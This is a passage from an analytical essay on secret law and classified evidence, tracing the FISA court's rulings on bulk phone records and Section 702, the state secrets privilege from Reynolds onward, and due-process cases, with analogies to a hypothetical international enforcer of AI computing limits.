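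Under the first proposal, the enforcer could not prosecute a company for crossing a secret limit. The notices would turn deep secrets into shallow ones, and the expiry date would stop a rule from staying hidden just because nobody had reconsidered it. Four years could be too long for AI, though, because better training methods might make a limit on computing power obsolete before anyone outside had read it.

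### What would an enforcer have to publish?

None of these writers was designing an AI enforcer, so the requirements below are inferences from their arguments.

| Position | What the enforcer would publish | What it could withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Fuller and Celano | Every rule that companies must follow, before enforcing it | Instructions that do not change what companies must do |
| Kant | Nothing automatically, but it must be able to announce the principle behind each rule | Details that the announced principle allows it to hide |
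| Kutz | All its law, including binding interpretations and rules for staff | Facts about particular cases |
| Donesa | The treaty | Interpretations seen by the overseers whom the treaty authorises |
| Defenders of secret rules for officials | The rules for companies | Rules that only staff apply |
| Gutmann and Thompson | The decision to permit secrecy, with its scope and reasons | Whatever falls within that scope |
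| Pozen | The existence and general subject of its secret rules | Their specific contents |
| Rudesill | Any rule that creates an offence, notice of other secret rules, and their text after a few years | The text of those other rules until then |

Publishing the computing limit and the standard of proof would satisfy most of the stricter demands without exposing an informant. *The Transparency Tax* (2018) distinguishes openness about what the law requires from openness about why, and argues that lawmakers can often be open about the requirement with little downside. The enforcer could likewise publish its rules while withholding its reasons for halting a particular run.

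A list of prohibited research methods is a harder case, since publishing it could spread the methods. The enforcer could publish the list's general subject and show the full list only to laboratories working in that field. Those laboratories would know what to avoid and could fairly face penalties. But the arrangement would resemble Celano's sealed envelopes, because no laboratory could check that its competitors had received the same list.

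## What happened when a secret court interpreted surveillance law?

Congress created the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court in 1978 to authorise and oversee surveillance under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), according to CNN's *Spy Court Fast Facts* (2026). Over time its judges also began to decide what surveillance laws meant. In 2006 one of them secretly approved the NSA's bulk collection of Americans' telephone records. Leaks and declassified files now let outsiders check some of what the court did.

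### How the court hears an application

In a typical case, the FBI wants to tap the phone of a suspected foreign spy. An agent swears to the facts, and the Attorney General or a deputy approves the application. One of the 11 judges chosen by the Chief Justice then decides, hearing only from the government, whether there is probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or is working for one.

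Judge Reggie Walton, then the court's presiding judge, described how the court reviews applications in a letter to the Senate Judiciary Committee in July 2013. The government usually sends a draft application about a week before it wants a ruling. A lawyer on the court's staff reads the draft, questions the Justice Department and writes an analysis for the judge. The judge may ask for more information, add conditions, call a hearing or signal that approval is unlikely. The government can then revise the application or drop it.

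If the judge refuses a final application, the government can appeal to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court of Review, whose three judges the Chief Justice also selects, and from there to the Supreme Court. If the judge approves, usually nobody appeals, because the target does not know about the order. A phone or internet company that receives an order can challenge it, but it must risk its own money to defend its customers' privacy. KIOS's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026) reports that a company that refuses to comply under Section 702 of the act, which covers foreigners abroad, risks a fine of $250,000 a day.

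If an AI enforcer secretly ordered a cloud provider to hand over its customers' usage records, those customers would likewise have to rely on the provider to object.

### How "relevant" came to cover nearly every call

Section 215 of the PATRIOT Act let the FBI ask the court for business records. In March 2006 Congress amended it to require the FBI to show reasonable grounds to believe the records were "relevant to an authorized investigation" of terrorism or foreign spying. An ordinary reader might think this covered records such as a suspect's phone bill.

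On 24 May 2006 Judge Malcolm Howard ordered phone companies to give the NSA records of all their customers' calls, every day. The records listed which number had called which, when, and for how long, but not what anyone said. The NSA had been collecting such records since 2001 on the president's authority alone. Howard wrote no opinion explaining why the statute allowed the court to authorise the programme.

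The government argued that the phone companies' entire collection of call records was relevant to the FBI's many open terrorism investigations. It reasoned that the collection would include some of the suspects' calls, but nobody could tell in advance which ones, so analysts needed to search all of it to trace a suspect's unknown contacts. Another of the court's judges, Colleen Kollar-Kotelly, had accepted similar reasoning about internet records in 2004.

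This argument has no obvious limit. Bank transfers and hotel bookings also contain traces of terrorists that nobody can pick out beforehand. If a treaty let the enforcer demand "records relevant to an undeclared training run", the same reasoning would let it collect the usage records of every cloud customer in the world, since any customer might be hiding such a run.

The court tried to make up for the breadth of the collection by restricting how the NSA could search it. An analyst had to start from a phone number for which there was a "reasonable, articulable suspicion" of a link to particular terrorist groups. NSA staff decided whether the suspicion was reasonable, without asking a judge. The analyst could then look at the numbers in contact with that one, at their contacts, and at their contacts' contacts. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency that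 reviews counter-terrorism programmes, later calculated that if each number had 75 new contacts, a single search could return the calling records of more than 420,000 numbers.

### The compliance failures of 2009

In January 2009 the Justice Department told the court that the NSA had been breaking this rule every day. As new records arrived, a computer compared them with an alert list of 17,835 phone numbers, only 1,935 of which had met the suspicion standard. The NSA had previously assured the court that all of them did. It explained that some of its staff had thought the restriction applied only after the records were archived.

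Walton did not accept this. On 2 March 2009 he wrote that the NSA had violated the court's privacy rules so often that this part of the scheme had "never functioned effectively". He let the collection continue but made the NSA seek the court's approval for each number it wanted to search, unless someone's life was in danger. In September, after the agency had reviewed its systems, he let its staff choose the numbers again.

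The judges held the necessary clearances, but they had been renewing the programme for almost three years on the basis of a false description. The NSA admitted that no single person there had a complete technical understanding of the system. The court had no inspectors who could examine the computers, and it learned of the problem only because the government reported it.

In October 2011 Judge John Bates, by then the presiding judge, noted that the government had disclosed a substantial misrepresentation about a major collection programme for the third time in less than three years. A court reviewing the enforcer's computing limits or sensors would probably need engineers with access to the equipment as well as lawyers with access to the file.

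### How other readers interpreted Section 215

In June 2013 *The Guardian* published one of the court's orders, which Edward Snowden had leaked. On 29 August Judge Claire Eagan wrote the court's first full opinion on why Section 215 allowed the programme. By the government's count, 14 judges had already approved the programme a total of 34 times.

Eagan treated relevance as a low standard, which the records met because the NSA's searches would not work without the whole set. She also reasoned that Congress had accepted this reading by renewing the section after the government offered members a classified explanation. She pointed out that no phone company had ever challenged an order.

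The review board could also read the classified material, but in January 2014 three of its five members reached the opposite conclusion, that Section 215 did not authorise the programme. They objected that the phone records had no connection to any particular investigation when the NSA collected them. The statute also allowed the FBI to obtain records, but these went to the NSA.

The leak also allowed a public court to answer the question. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) was a customer of the Verizon company named in the published order, so it could show that the programme affected it. On 7 May 2015, in *ACLU v. Clapper*, the federal appeals court for the Second Circuit unanimously ruled that the statute did not permit bulk collection. Judge Gerard Lynch wrote that an "authorized investigation" meant a particular inquiry, and that even grand juries' broad subpoenas had never reached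 this far. He also rejected the idea that Congress had approved the government's reading, because the public and many members of Congress had not known about it.

The Second Circuit did not order an immediate halt, because Section 215 was about to expire and Congress was debating what to do. Congress ended bulk collection under the section that June, with a six-month transition period. The surveillance court then allowed the collection to resume during that period. Judge Michael Mosman wrote that the Second Circuit's ruling did not bind the surveillance court, and that he disagreed with it.

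Lynch's panel disagreed with the surveillance court, but that alone does not prove the surveillance court wrong. Judges often differ over broad wording, and a district judge in New York had sided with the government earlier in the same case. But the surveillance court had renewed the programme for seven years without hearing an opponent or publishing its reasons, and the government's argument lost when an appeals court heard both sides.

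Officials had also told the public that the programme was vital. The review board examined the classified details of the successes the agencies cited and found no case in which the phone records had made a concrete difference to an investigation of a threat to the United States. In one case the records had arguably helped identify an unknown suspect, a San Diego taxi driver who had sent money to the Somali group al-Shabaab, but the board believed the FBI could probably have found him without them. Two members, Rachel Brand and Elisebeth Collins Cook, disagreed with this measure of usefulness. They argued that the records could also help officials rule out a domestic link to a foreign plot and concentrate on other leads.

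### Is the court too deferential?

From 1979 to 2012 the government submitted about 34,000 applications for surveillance and searches under FISA, and the court rejected 11, according to the Justice Department's annual reports. Critics have called the court a rubber stamp. In October 2013 Walton told senators that the court's questions or decisions had led to substantive changes in 24.4% of applications over the previous three months.

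The approval rate leaves out applications that the government withdrew after a judge or staff lawyer raised doubts about the draft. It also reflects how carefully the Justice Department chooses what to submit. Ordinary American judges also rarely refuse wiretaps in criminal cases. A high approval rate could therefore come from a deferential court or from a cautious government that knows what the court will accept.

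Walton's figure shows that the judges and their staff did more than sign what the government submitted. But it covers only three months, and it doesn't measure how many of the changed applications the court should have refused. A judge might shorten an order from 90 days to 60 when there were no grounds for any surveillance. Frequent changes might also mean that the government wrote poor drafts.

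Later statistics are more detailed but have the same limits. The federal courts reported that the surveillance court received 1,614 applications in 2017. It granted 1,147 as submitted, modified 391, denied 50 in part and denied 26 in full. Like the older figures, these give every application equal weight. The 2006 order covering nearly every phone in the country counted once, as would an order to tap one suspected spy.

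To find out whether the court is deferential, an independent reviewer would have to examine the evidence behind a sample of applications and decide them again. The Justice Department's inspector general has done part of that work.

### The Carter Page applications

Carter Page had advised Donald Trump's 2016 presidential campaign. The FBI suspected him of working with Russia, and between October 2016 and June 2017 four different judges of the court approved surveillance of him. In December 2019 Michael Horowitz, the inspector general, reported 17 significant errors and omissions in the four applications.

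For example, the FBI did not tell the court that Page had for years been an approved contact of another US agency and had told that agency about some of his meetings with Russian intelligence officers. The FBI also relied on reports by Christopher Steele, a former British intelligence officer. Steele's main source contradicted parts of those reports in an interview with agents, but the FBI left the contradictions out of its later applications. An FBI lawyer, Kevin Clinesmith, altered an email to state that Page had not been a source for the other agency, and later pleaded guilty to making a false statement.

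Horowitz found no documentary or testimonial evidence that the agents who prepared the applications had intentionally misled the court, but he wrote that they had not given satisfactory explanations for their errors. The Justice Department later conceded that at least two of the four applications lacked a sufficient basis.

Horowitz's staff examined more than a million documents and interviewed over 100 witnesses, while the judges had only the FBI's application and its answers to their questions. A more sceptical judge might have asked better questions about Steele, but could not have known that Page had helped another agency unless someone volunteered that fact.

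To find out whether the Page case was unusual, Horowitz sampled 29 other applications involving Americans. The FBI is supposed to keep a file of documents supporting every factual statement in an application, but it could not find the file for four of the 29. The auditors found apparent errors or unsupported statements in all of the other 25, with an average of about 20 each. The Justice Department then looked for evidence elsewhere and confirmed 209 errors in the 29 applications, four of which it considered material.

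Many of the errors in the sample were small, such as a wrong date, so it doesn't show that most of the surveillance was unjustified. But judges had been trusting a checking process that often had not worked. Horowitz reported in 2021 that the supporting file was missing entirely or in part for at least 183 of more than 7,000 applications. An overseer could test the enforcer's accusations in the same way, by regularly comparing a random selection with the raw intelligence. If the auditors picked the file behind the halt order on the data centre, they might discover that the informant had also named a different building.

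### Outside lawyers and published opinions

Well before the Snowden leaks, *Wyden Seeks Declassification of FISA Court Opinions*, from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), said the court had produced a "secret body of common law". It also noted that Bates had acknowledged several "legally significant decisions that remain classified". Senator Dianne Feinstein, who generally supported the intelligence agencies, agreed that more of the court's opinions should be public, according to FAS's *Senators Ask Surveillance Court to Summarize Opinions*. Walton replied to her and her colleagues in March 2013 that the facts and the law were often so intertwined that summaries could mislead.

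In June 2015 Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act, which ended bulk collection under Section 215 and created the court's panel of at least five outside advisers. These advisers are eligible for security clearances and are known as amici curiae, or "friends of the court". When an application raises a new or significant legal question, the court must appoint one unless it finds this inappropriate. An amicus can argue for privacy but does not represent the target and has no right to appeal. The act also requires the Director of National Intelligence to review each of the court's significant legal opinions and publish as much of it as practicable, or at least a summary.

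The court has appointed amici in only a small fraction of its cases. In 2017 it appointed none, according to the federal courts' annual report. In three matters that year, the court told the government it was considering an appointment, and the government then dropped the application or changed it to remove the issue that had prompted the warning. The possibility of an amicus can therefore affect applications even when the court doesn't appoint one.

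Amici have both lost and won. In 2015 Amy Jeffress, a former Justice Department lawyer, argued that the FBI had too much freedom to search Section 702 data for evidence of ordinary crimes, but the judge rejected her objections. In 2018 amici opposed the FBI's refusal to keep separate records of its searches for Americans. The court agreed with them, and the Court of Review upheld the ruling in 2019. The *Wyden Statement on New Revelations About Spying on Americans*, from Senator Ron Wyden's office, criticized Congress for renewing the law the year before without requiring a count of these searches. The declassified opinion then showed that the FBI was able to count them after all.

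The court would probably not have appointed an amicus for the Carter Page applications, since their main problem was false and missing facts, not a new question of law. In 2024 Congress made appointing an amicus the default in the court's yearly review of Section 702, although the court may still decline.

Officials have published significant opinions more regularly than the court has appointed amici, though often after a long delay. The table lists some of the court's main rulings on Section 702.

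| Date of ruling | Published | Delay | What readers learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2018 | October 2019 | 12 months | The FBI had run many improper searches for Americans and was not recording such searches separately |
| December 2019 | September 2020 | 9 months | Improper searches had continued |
| November 2020 | April 2021 | 5 months | FBI staff had looked for evidence of domestic crimes without the required court orders |
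| April 2022 | May 2023 | 13 months | The FBI had searched for protesters and political donors |
| April 2023 | July 2023 | 3 months | Compliance had improved, but the FBI had improperly searched for a US senator and a state judge |
| March 2026 | Not by 4 December 2026 | Over 8 months so far | Only what the press and senators have reported |

Demand Progress, a campaign group, called the abuses described in the 2022 ruling "unmatched since the days of J. Edgar Hoover", the FBI director who spied on civil rights leaders. Its reaction shows how publishing a ruling can start a political argument, which the court has no power to do. An eight-month delay is not unusual compared with the earlier rulings. But in 2026 the government also had a 180-day deadline, and Congress was deciding whether to renew the law.

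### The opinion of 17 March 2026

Each year under Section 702, judges approve the intelligence agencies' rules for handling what they collect and a certification that sets the scope of the surveillance. The agencies then choose individual targets without a judge's approval. The targets must be foreigners believed to be outside the United States, and there were an estimated 349,823 of them in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). When a target writes to an American, the message also goes into a database, which the FBI may search for that American without a warrant.

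Since 2024 the law has required approval, a written justification and a record for each such search. But the agencies also had filters for sorting results, so an analyst could call up a foreign target's messages and then narrow them to those involving a particular American. On 17 March 2026 the court decided that this narrowing was itself a search of the American and ordered the agencies to rebuild the filters. It still authorised another year of surveillance. The opinion is classified, so these details come from IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance*, which draws on reporting by WIRED and *The New York Times*.

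The FBI had already had trouble with such a tool. Mediafax's *Guvernul SUA ține secretă o hotărâre* (2026) describes a "participants filter" that let agents find people in contact with a target and open their messages. In February 2025 the Justice Department told the court that the tool had run searches that nobody had properly counted. The FBI switched it off the next month and later restored it with changes the department had approved.

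The missing records make the government's statistics hard to interpret. The FBI reported 119,383 searches for Americans in 2022, 5,518 in 2024 and 7,413 in 2025. But Homeland Security News Wire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* points out that searches made through filters could be missing from both the annual count and the audits. Eight days after the ruling, a government fact sheet put the FBI's compliance rate at 98.9%. Auditors could have calculated that rate honestly while missing every search that left no record.

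*The Writ Rides the Defense Bill*, a pseudonymous essay by Locke Step, contrasts database searches with the Page case. Horowitz could count the errors in the Page applications because agents had put their claims in writing and sworn to them. A database search leaves only a log entry, and a search through a filter might not leave even that.

This time the judges ruled against the government on an important question. The Justice Department decided to appeal, according to press reports, and no outcome is public. The court's interpretation of what counts as a search remains secret law, even though it protects the public.

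### The missed publication date

Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat who has served on the Intelligence Committee since before Section 702 existed, wanted the ruling published before Congress voted on renewing the law. In *FISA*, a speech to the Senate on 16 April, Wyden (2026) described "major compliance problems" that affected Americans' constitutional rights. He also warned of a separate secret interpretation of Section 702 that several administrations had relied on. Mother Jones' *Congress Is in Chaos Over a Surveillance Law* (2026) reports that some journalists confused the two. The mistake was easy to make because outsiders could read neither document.

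At the end of April, Congress extended the law for 45 days. The Intercept (2026) reported that the leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee agreed to ask for the opinion's release in return for Senator Ron Wyden's cooperation. Tom Cotton, the Republican chairman, and Mark Warner, the senior Democrat, wrote that they expected publication within 15 days. Wyden's office reproduced their letter in *Wyden Secures Commitment to Release Classified Surveillance Opinion Before FISA 702 Debate* (2026). The administration ignored the request, according to his office's *Wyden Statement on Trump Administration Ignoring Request from Senate Intelligence Committee Leadership*.

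Gag rules on legislators barred Wyden from telling the public what the court had found. Wyden (2026) told colleagues on 3 June that he had left a classified letter about the findings in a secure room at the Senate, where senators and their cleared staff could read it before voting.

Section 702 lapsed on 12 June after Democrats refused to extend it while Bill Pulte was acting Director of National Intelligence, and the House rejected a short extension by 198 votes to 218. President Trump had picked Pulte, a housing regulator known for attacking the president's opponents. The hidden opinion had little to do with the lapse.

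The surveillance continued after the statute lapsed because the statute allows collection until the court's yearly approval expires, which the Brennan Center calculates will be on 17 March 2027. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) therefore calls the court's order, which the public cannot read, the only legal document keeping the programme running.

In July, Todd Blanche, then acting attorney general, told senators in writing that he expected the opinion to come out before the legal deadline. The deadline of 13 September, 180 days after the ruling, passed without a release. Baratta (2026), in *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion*, notes that the office of the Director of National Intelligence had the duty to review and publish the opinion. Jay Clayton, who now also leads the Super Intelligence Force, took over that office in late July.

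On 26 October Wyden and Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, wrote to Clayton and Blanche, demanding the opinion, an explanation and the names of the officials responsible by 6 November. They accused the administration of trying to get Section 702 renewed while withholding information from Congress and the public. *US Government Hiding Secret Court Ruling About How It Spies on Americans* quotes them asking why anyone should trust officials to obey the law's other limits if they would not follow a simple order to publish.

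The administration has not given a public reason. It may have wanted to wait for the appeal, or to protect details of how the filters work. Either reason might explain withholding parts of the opinion, but officials also did not publish an unclassified summary of the court's legal conclusions, which the law allowed.

### November and December

The 6 November deadline passed with no publicly reported reply to the senators. Democrats had won control of both houses of the next Congress, which made the timing of a renewal more important. Clayton, Blanche and John Ratcliffe, the CIA director, wrote to congressional leaders asking them to restore Section 702 before the new members took their seats. Mother Jones' *Privacy advocates push Dems to do something about warrantless surveillance* (2026) predicts that the new Congress will demand stronger warrant requirements.

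*Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reports that Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, proposed attaching the renewal to the annual defence bill. Members who wanted a warrant rule could then oppose the renewal only by voting against the whole defence bill. More than 25 civil society groups wrote on 12 November to object.

Supporters of a quick renewal argue that companies might stop cooperating if the court's approval expired. Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center replies that an application for a new certification automatically extends the old one until the court rules. Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* reports that Clayton himself testified in November that the lapse had not substantially reduced the number of foreign communications collected. The newsletter adds that the government had given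 Congress four successive reports on its compliance with Section 702 without declassifying any of them.

On 24 November, EPIC sued the Office of the Director of National Intelligence under the Freedom of Information Act for not answering its request for the March opinion. Common Dreams reported in *House Progressives Renew Push to Strip US-Israeli Military Integration From NDAA* that negotiators were still working on the defence bill at the start of December. As of 4 December, the opinion remained unpublished, and there was no report that Congress had renewed the law.

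## What can a judge do when the government says the evidence is too secret to disclose?

The surveillance court exists to read classified files. Ordinary judges come across such files only when a lawsuit or prosecution depends on one. An official may then say the file is too sensitive for the other side, or even the judge, to see. The judge's options depend largely on how the government is using the secrecy.

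When the government uses secrecy to block a claim against itself, American judges usually remove the secret evidence from the case, so that neither side can use it. For example, an enforcer's inspectors might damage a data centre while looking for hidden chips, and the enforcer might refuse to hand over its inspection report when the company sues for compensation. If the government instead uses secret evidence to justify coercion, such as halting the company's training run because of an informant's report that it will not show, judges often read the evidence in private and let the government rely on it.

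### The rules from a plane crash

In October 1948 an Air Force B-29 bomber testing secret electronic equipment caught fire and crashed near Waycross, Georgia. The widows of three civilian engineers sued the government and asked for the official accident report and the statements of the three surviving crew members. A district judge ordered the Air Force to let him read the documents privately. It refused, so he treated its negligence as proven and awarded the widows $225,000. An appeals court agreed with him, but the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for the government in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953). That decision still governs the state secrets privilege, the government's power to keep evidence out of a lawsuit because disclosure would harm national security.

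Only the government can claim the privilege, although a private company may benefit when it does. The head of the department that controls the information must formally make the claim after personally considering the matter. This makes a senior official answerable for the claim, but that official is not necessarily neutral, because the plaintiff may be suing the same department.

The judge then asks whether there is a "reasonable danger" that disclosure would expose military matters that ought to stay secret. How hard the judge presses the government depends on how badly the other side needs the evidence. The justices thought the widows' need was weak because the Air Force had offered to let the widows' lawyers question the three survivors about anything that was not classified, and the widows had not taken up the offer. Even the most compelling need cannot defeat the privilege once the judge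 is satisfied that military secrets are at stake.

A judge may rule on the government's claim without ever reading the document. Chief Justice Fred Vinson wrote that judges must not surrender control of the evidence to "the caprice of executive officers". He also wrote that if the circumstances alone show a reasonable danger to national security, the judge should not insist on reading the document, even alone in chambers. In this case, the plane had been testing secret electronics at a time of military preparation, and the Supreme Court upheld the claim on that basis without reading the accident report. Fisher (2008), a specialist in constitutional law, objects in his Senate testimony, *Examining the State Secrets Privilege*, that a judge who sees only the officials' assertions cannot detect caprice.

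A successful secrecy claim removes the document from the case, which continues with the remaining evidence. The widows could still try to prove negligence through the survivors, whom they apparently questioned before settling for $170,000, about three-quarters of the original award.

### What the accident report contained

Judy Palya Loether was seven weeks old when her father, one of the engineers, died in the crash. The Los Angeles Times article *A Daughter Discovers What Really Happened* describes how, in February 2000, she came across a website selling old Air Force accident reports, which had been closed to the public until 1996. She paid $63 for the report on the crash, hoping to learn about her father's secret work. It contained almost nothing about that, but it described a series of mistakes, including a pilot shutting down the wrong engine and maintenance staff failing to fit heat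 shields meant to reduce the risk of engine fires.

The report contained some military information. In *Herring v. United States*, a brief opposing the families' later attempt to reopen the case, the Justice Department points out that the report referred to an "electronics project" that needed an aircraft able to drop bombs and fly at 20,000 feet or higher. The report also set out technical remedies for the B-29's engine trouble. Fisher replies that newspapers had described the plane's altitude and its confidential equipment the day after the crash, and that the Air Force could have blacked out anything sensitive. An enemy might more plausibly have used the engine details, but the widows needed those details to prove negligence.

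The families asked the courts to set aside the settlement, arguing that the government had committed fraud. The Supreme Court refused their request in 2003, and the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit rejected a second attempt in 2005. The appeals court required proof that an officer of the court had intentionally committed fraud against the court itself and had actually deceived it. Because the families accused officials of lying under oath, they also had to prove perjury.

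The families failed because the judges read the word "its" differently. The Air Force secretary had warned against disclosing the plane's mission or "information concerning its operation". The families took "its" to mean the secret equipment, which the report hardly mentioned. The judges thought it more naturally referred to the aircraft, as the widows' own lawyers had read it in the 1950s. The report discussed the aircraft's engines at length, so the secretary's statement could be truthful.

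The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, which defends journalists' legal rights, says the declassified records prove that the military's sworn statements were false. The Third Circuit had to decide only whether the officials' statements could be read as truthful, not whether releasing the report would have harmed anyone. An official can exaggerate a danger without committing perjury. The ordinary procedure for reopening a federal judgment because of fraud or misrepresentation has a one-year deadline, which had passed more than forty years before the families could read the report.

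### When the whole case disappears

The government invoked the state secrets privilege five times between 1953 and 1970 and 50 times between 1970 and 1994, according to the Los Angeles Times. After the September 2001 attacks, it used the privilege to block suits over secret wiretapping and alleged torture, according to EBSCO's *State Secrets Doctrine*. In some of these cases, the government wanted the court to dismiss the entire suit rather than exclude one document.

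Khaled El-Masri, a German citizen, said that Macedonian officers seized him at the end of 2003 and handed him to the CIA, which held and abused him in Afghanistan for about four months. He sued a former CIA director and several companies. In 2007 the federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit upheld the dismissal of his case, even though much of his story was already public. It reasoned that he could prove his claim only by showing how the CIA staffed and supervised such operations, and that the defendants could not defend themselves without revealing the same information.

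Five other men sued Jeppesen Dataplan, a Boeing subsidiary, for allegedly planning the flights that took them to be tortured. In 2010 the Ninth Circuit dismissed their case by six votes to five. The majority accepted for the sake of argument that the men might prove their claim from public evidence, but thought Jeppesen could not defend itself without the risk of revealing secrets. The government's privilege therefore protected a company from having to answer the claim at all. A cloud provider that secretly helped an AI enforcer might expect the same protection if American courts treated the enforcer's secrets like the CIA's.

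El-Masri had more success at the European Court of Human Rights, which in 2012 accepted his account and found Macedonia responsible for his treatment. The judges relied on evidence such as flight records and a statement by a former Macedonian interior minister, and did not need the CIA's files. His case shows that the facts can sometimes be established even after another court has dismissed a case. But he was suing a different government, which had no comparable power to have the case dismissed.

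In March 2022 the US Supreme Court strengthened the government's position in two cases on consecutive days. In the first, Abu Zubaydah, a prisoner at Guantánamo Bay, wanted two former CIA contractors to testify for a Polish criminal investigation into his detention and torture. A former Polish president and the European Court of Human Rights had already confirmed in substance that there was a secret CIA prison in Poland. The justices held that the US government could still refuse to confirm or deny it, because foreign intelligence services need to trust the CIA to keep its promises of secrecy. They treated confirmation by the contractors as close to confirmation by the CIA, and ended his request for evidence. Justice Elena Kagan accepted that the prison's location was privileged but would have let him ask about his treatment without mentioning the location.

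In *FBI v. Fazaga*, three Muslim men in California accused the FBI of using an informant to spy on them because of their religion. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act has a procedure under which a judge can read surveillance material in private and decide whether the surveillance was lawful. The Ninth Circuit had ruled that this procedure replaced the state secrets privilege in such cases, so the judge should examine the material instead of dismissing the claims. The Supreme Court unanimously held that the procedure did not replace the privilege. It did not decide whether the district court had been right to dismiss the claims.

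A global enforcer might not need such a privilege, because international organisations usually have immunity from suits in national courts. A company suing the enforcer could lose before anyone asked to see a document. The rules on secret evidence would matter only if the states that created the enforcer also set up a court to hear cases against it, or waived part of its immunity.

### The deportation flights

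On 15 March 2025 the Trump administration used the Alien Enemies Act of 1798 to fly Venezuelans it accused of gang membership to El Salvador. Chief Judge James Boasberg was used to classified evidence because he had earlier presided over the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court. Two planes were already in the air when he ordered the government to bring back anyone it was removing under the act. The government did not bring them back, and the passengers went to a Salvadoran prison.

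Boasberg tried to establish whether officials had defied him. His 16 April opinion, *J.G.G. v. Trump* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2025), recounts that a government lawyer refused to give him flight details, even privately, citing diplomatic and security concerns. The day before that refusal, officials had reposted a three-minute video showing the planes, the runway and many of the prisoners' faces. Boasberg asked five questions about when the flights left and landed, when the prisoners changed hands, and how many were on board.

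The government responded by invoking the state secrets privilege. *Administration invokes state secrets privilege to shield info on deportation flights* (Faulders and Charalambous, 2025) reports that three cabinet officials supplied sworn statements, which fitted the Reynolds requirement that the head of a department make the claim. The Justice Department also drew on Reynolds to argue that the court did not need the information. In a filing quoted by Law & Crime, it said it made no legal difference whether the planes carried "one TdA terrorist or a thousand", referring to the gang Tren de Aragua.

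A judge can sometimes rule without the secret evidence by using what the government has already admitted. Despite the government's secrecy claim, Boasberg found probable cause that officials had committed criminal contempt. He relied on the government's own privilege notice, which conceded that the passengers left the planes abroad after his written order, together with the hearing record and public flight data.

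The appeals court then stopped Boasberg's contempt inquiry. Law Dork's *D.C. Circuit Trump appointees again block contempt inquiry* (2026) reports that pairs of judges appointed by Trump halted his efforts four times in about a year. During this period the government admitted that Kristi Noem, then secretary of homeland security, had decided not to return the flights. In April 2026 a divided panel ordered an end to the inquiry. CBS News' *Appeals court shuts down criminal contempt probe over deportation flights* reports that Judge Neomi Rao objected to an open-ended investigation of executive decisions on national security. The panel thus protected those decisions by limiting the judge's authority to investigate, without ruling on the secrecy of the flight details.

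The full appeals court reheard the dispute on 29 September 2026. Its judges often seemed sceptical of the government's case but did not indicate when they would rule, according to Associated Press' *Appeals court weighs fate of judge's contempt probe* (2026). Boasberg had already decided the underlying issue in December 2025, finding that the government had denied the deported men due process, as Techdirt notes. He could decide that without knowing exactly when each plane landed.

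### When secrecy supports coercion

The widows in Reynolds pointed out that a prosecutor who withholds evidence the defendant needs may have to let the defendant go free. Vinson replied that this rule exists because a government that prosecutes someone also has a duty to see that justice is done, so it would be unconscionable to bring the charge and then hide material that might support the defence. He held that the rule did not help the widows because the Air Force was the defendant rather than the prosecutor, in a suit that Congress had permitted.

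An enforcer that halts a training run is more like the prosecutor. But American courts have not applied the criminal rule to every kind of coercion. When the government orders a company to sell its property or bars someone from flying, judges usually require it to disclose only its unclassified evidence.

In 2012 Ralls, an American company owned by two Chinese citizens, bought four wind-farm projects in Oregon near airspace used by the Navy. President Obama ordered it to sell them on national security grounds. In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), the appeals court in Washington held that the government should have told Ralls about the unclassified evidence and given it a chance to respond. The court accepted that it could not review the president's judgement about the security risk, and its ruling did not give Ralls the right to keep the wind farms.

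People on the No Fly List, which bars suspected terrorists from boarding planes, used to receive even less information. If they complained, the government sent a letter that neither confirmed nor denied that they were on the list. Judge Anna Brown ruled in 2014 that this was unconstitutional. Under the revised procedure, American citizens and permanent residents who have been refused boarding can learn whether they are on the list and may receive an unclassified summary of the reasons, though in some cases the government gives none. The Ninth Circuit upheld the revised procedure in 2019 for the remaining people in Brown's case.

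Police detained Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford, at San Francisco airport in January 2005 because her name was on the No Fly List. The government fought her lawsuit for years, and Attorney General Eric Holder claimed the state secrets privilege over information about her status. After a trial, Judge William Alsup found in 2014 that an FBI agent had put her on the list by misreading a form and ticking the wrong boxes. A summary of the intelligence against her would not have revealed the mistake, because the agent had not meant to list her.

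The government can also reverse its decision before a judge rules. It removed Yonas Fikre, an American citizen, from the No Fly List in 2016 and promised not to restore him based on the information it then had. In 2024 the Supreme Court unanimously allowed his suit to continue because the government had not shown that it would not put him back on the list. Without this rule, an enforcer could avoid ever defending its evidence by lifting a halt order the day before a hearing.

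Foreign groups that the State Department designates as terrorist organisations have slightly different protections. Supporting such a group is a crime, and banks must freeze its money. The statute allows officials to show their classified evidence only to the reviewing court. But the appeals court in Washington has required them to show the unclassified evidence to any group with a sufficient presence in the United States, normally before they decide on the designation. In 2010 the court told the department to reconsider its designation of the People's Mojahedin, an Iranian opposition group, because the group had not had a proper chance to rebut the unclassified evidence.

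The Ninth Circuit went further in a case about Al Haramain, an Islamic charity in Oregon whose assets the Treasury had frozen. It ruled in 2011 that the Treasury should have considered giving the charity a summary of the classified evidence or letting a security-cleared lawyer see it. But the judges, who had read the file, upheld the designation because they were convinced that a fairer procedure would not have changed the result. Their conclusion is hard to assess because the charity never had the chance to explain the classified evidence.

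In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court avoided this problem by relying only on the public record. Congress had required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to the American market, and the government filed classified evidence that TikTok's lawyers could not see. The justices upheld the law based on public evidence that included the amount of data TikTok collected from about 170 million Americans and the Chinese laws that could force its owner to share it. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote separately that he was glad the court had not considered the secret filing. But members of Congress had received classified briefings before voting, so secret evidence may still have influenced the law.

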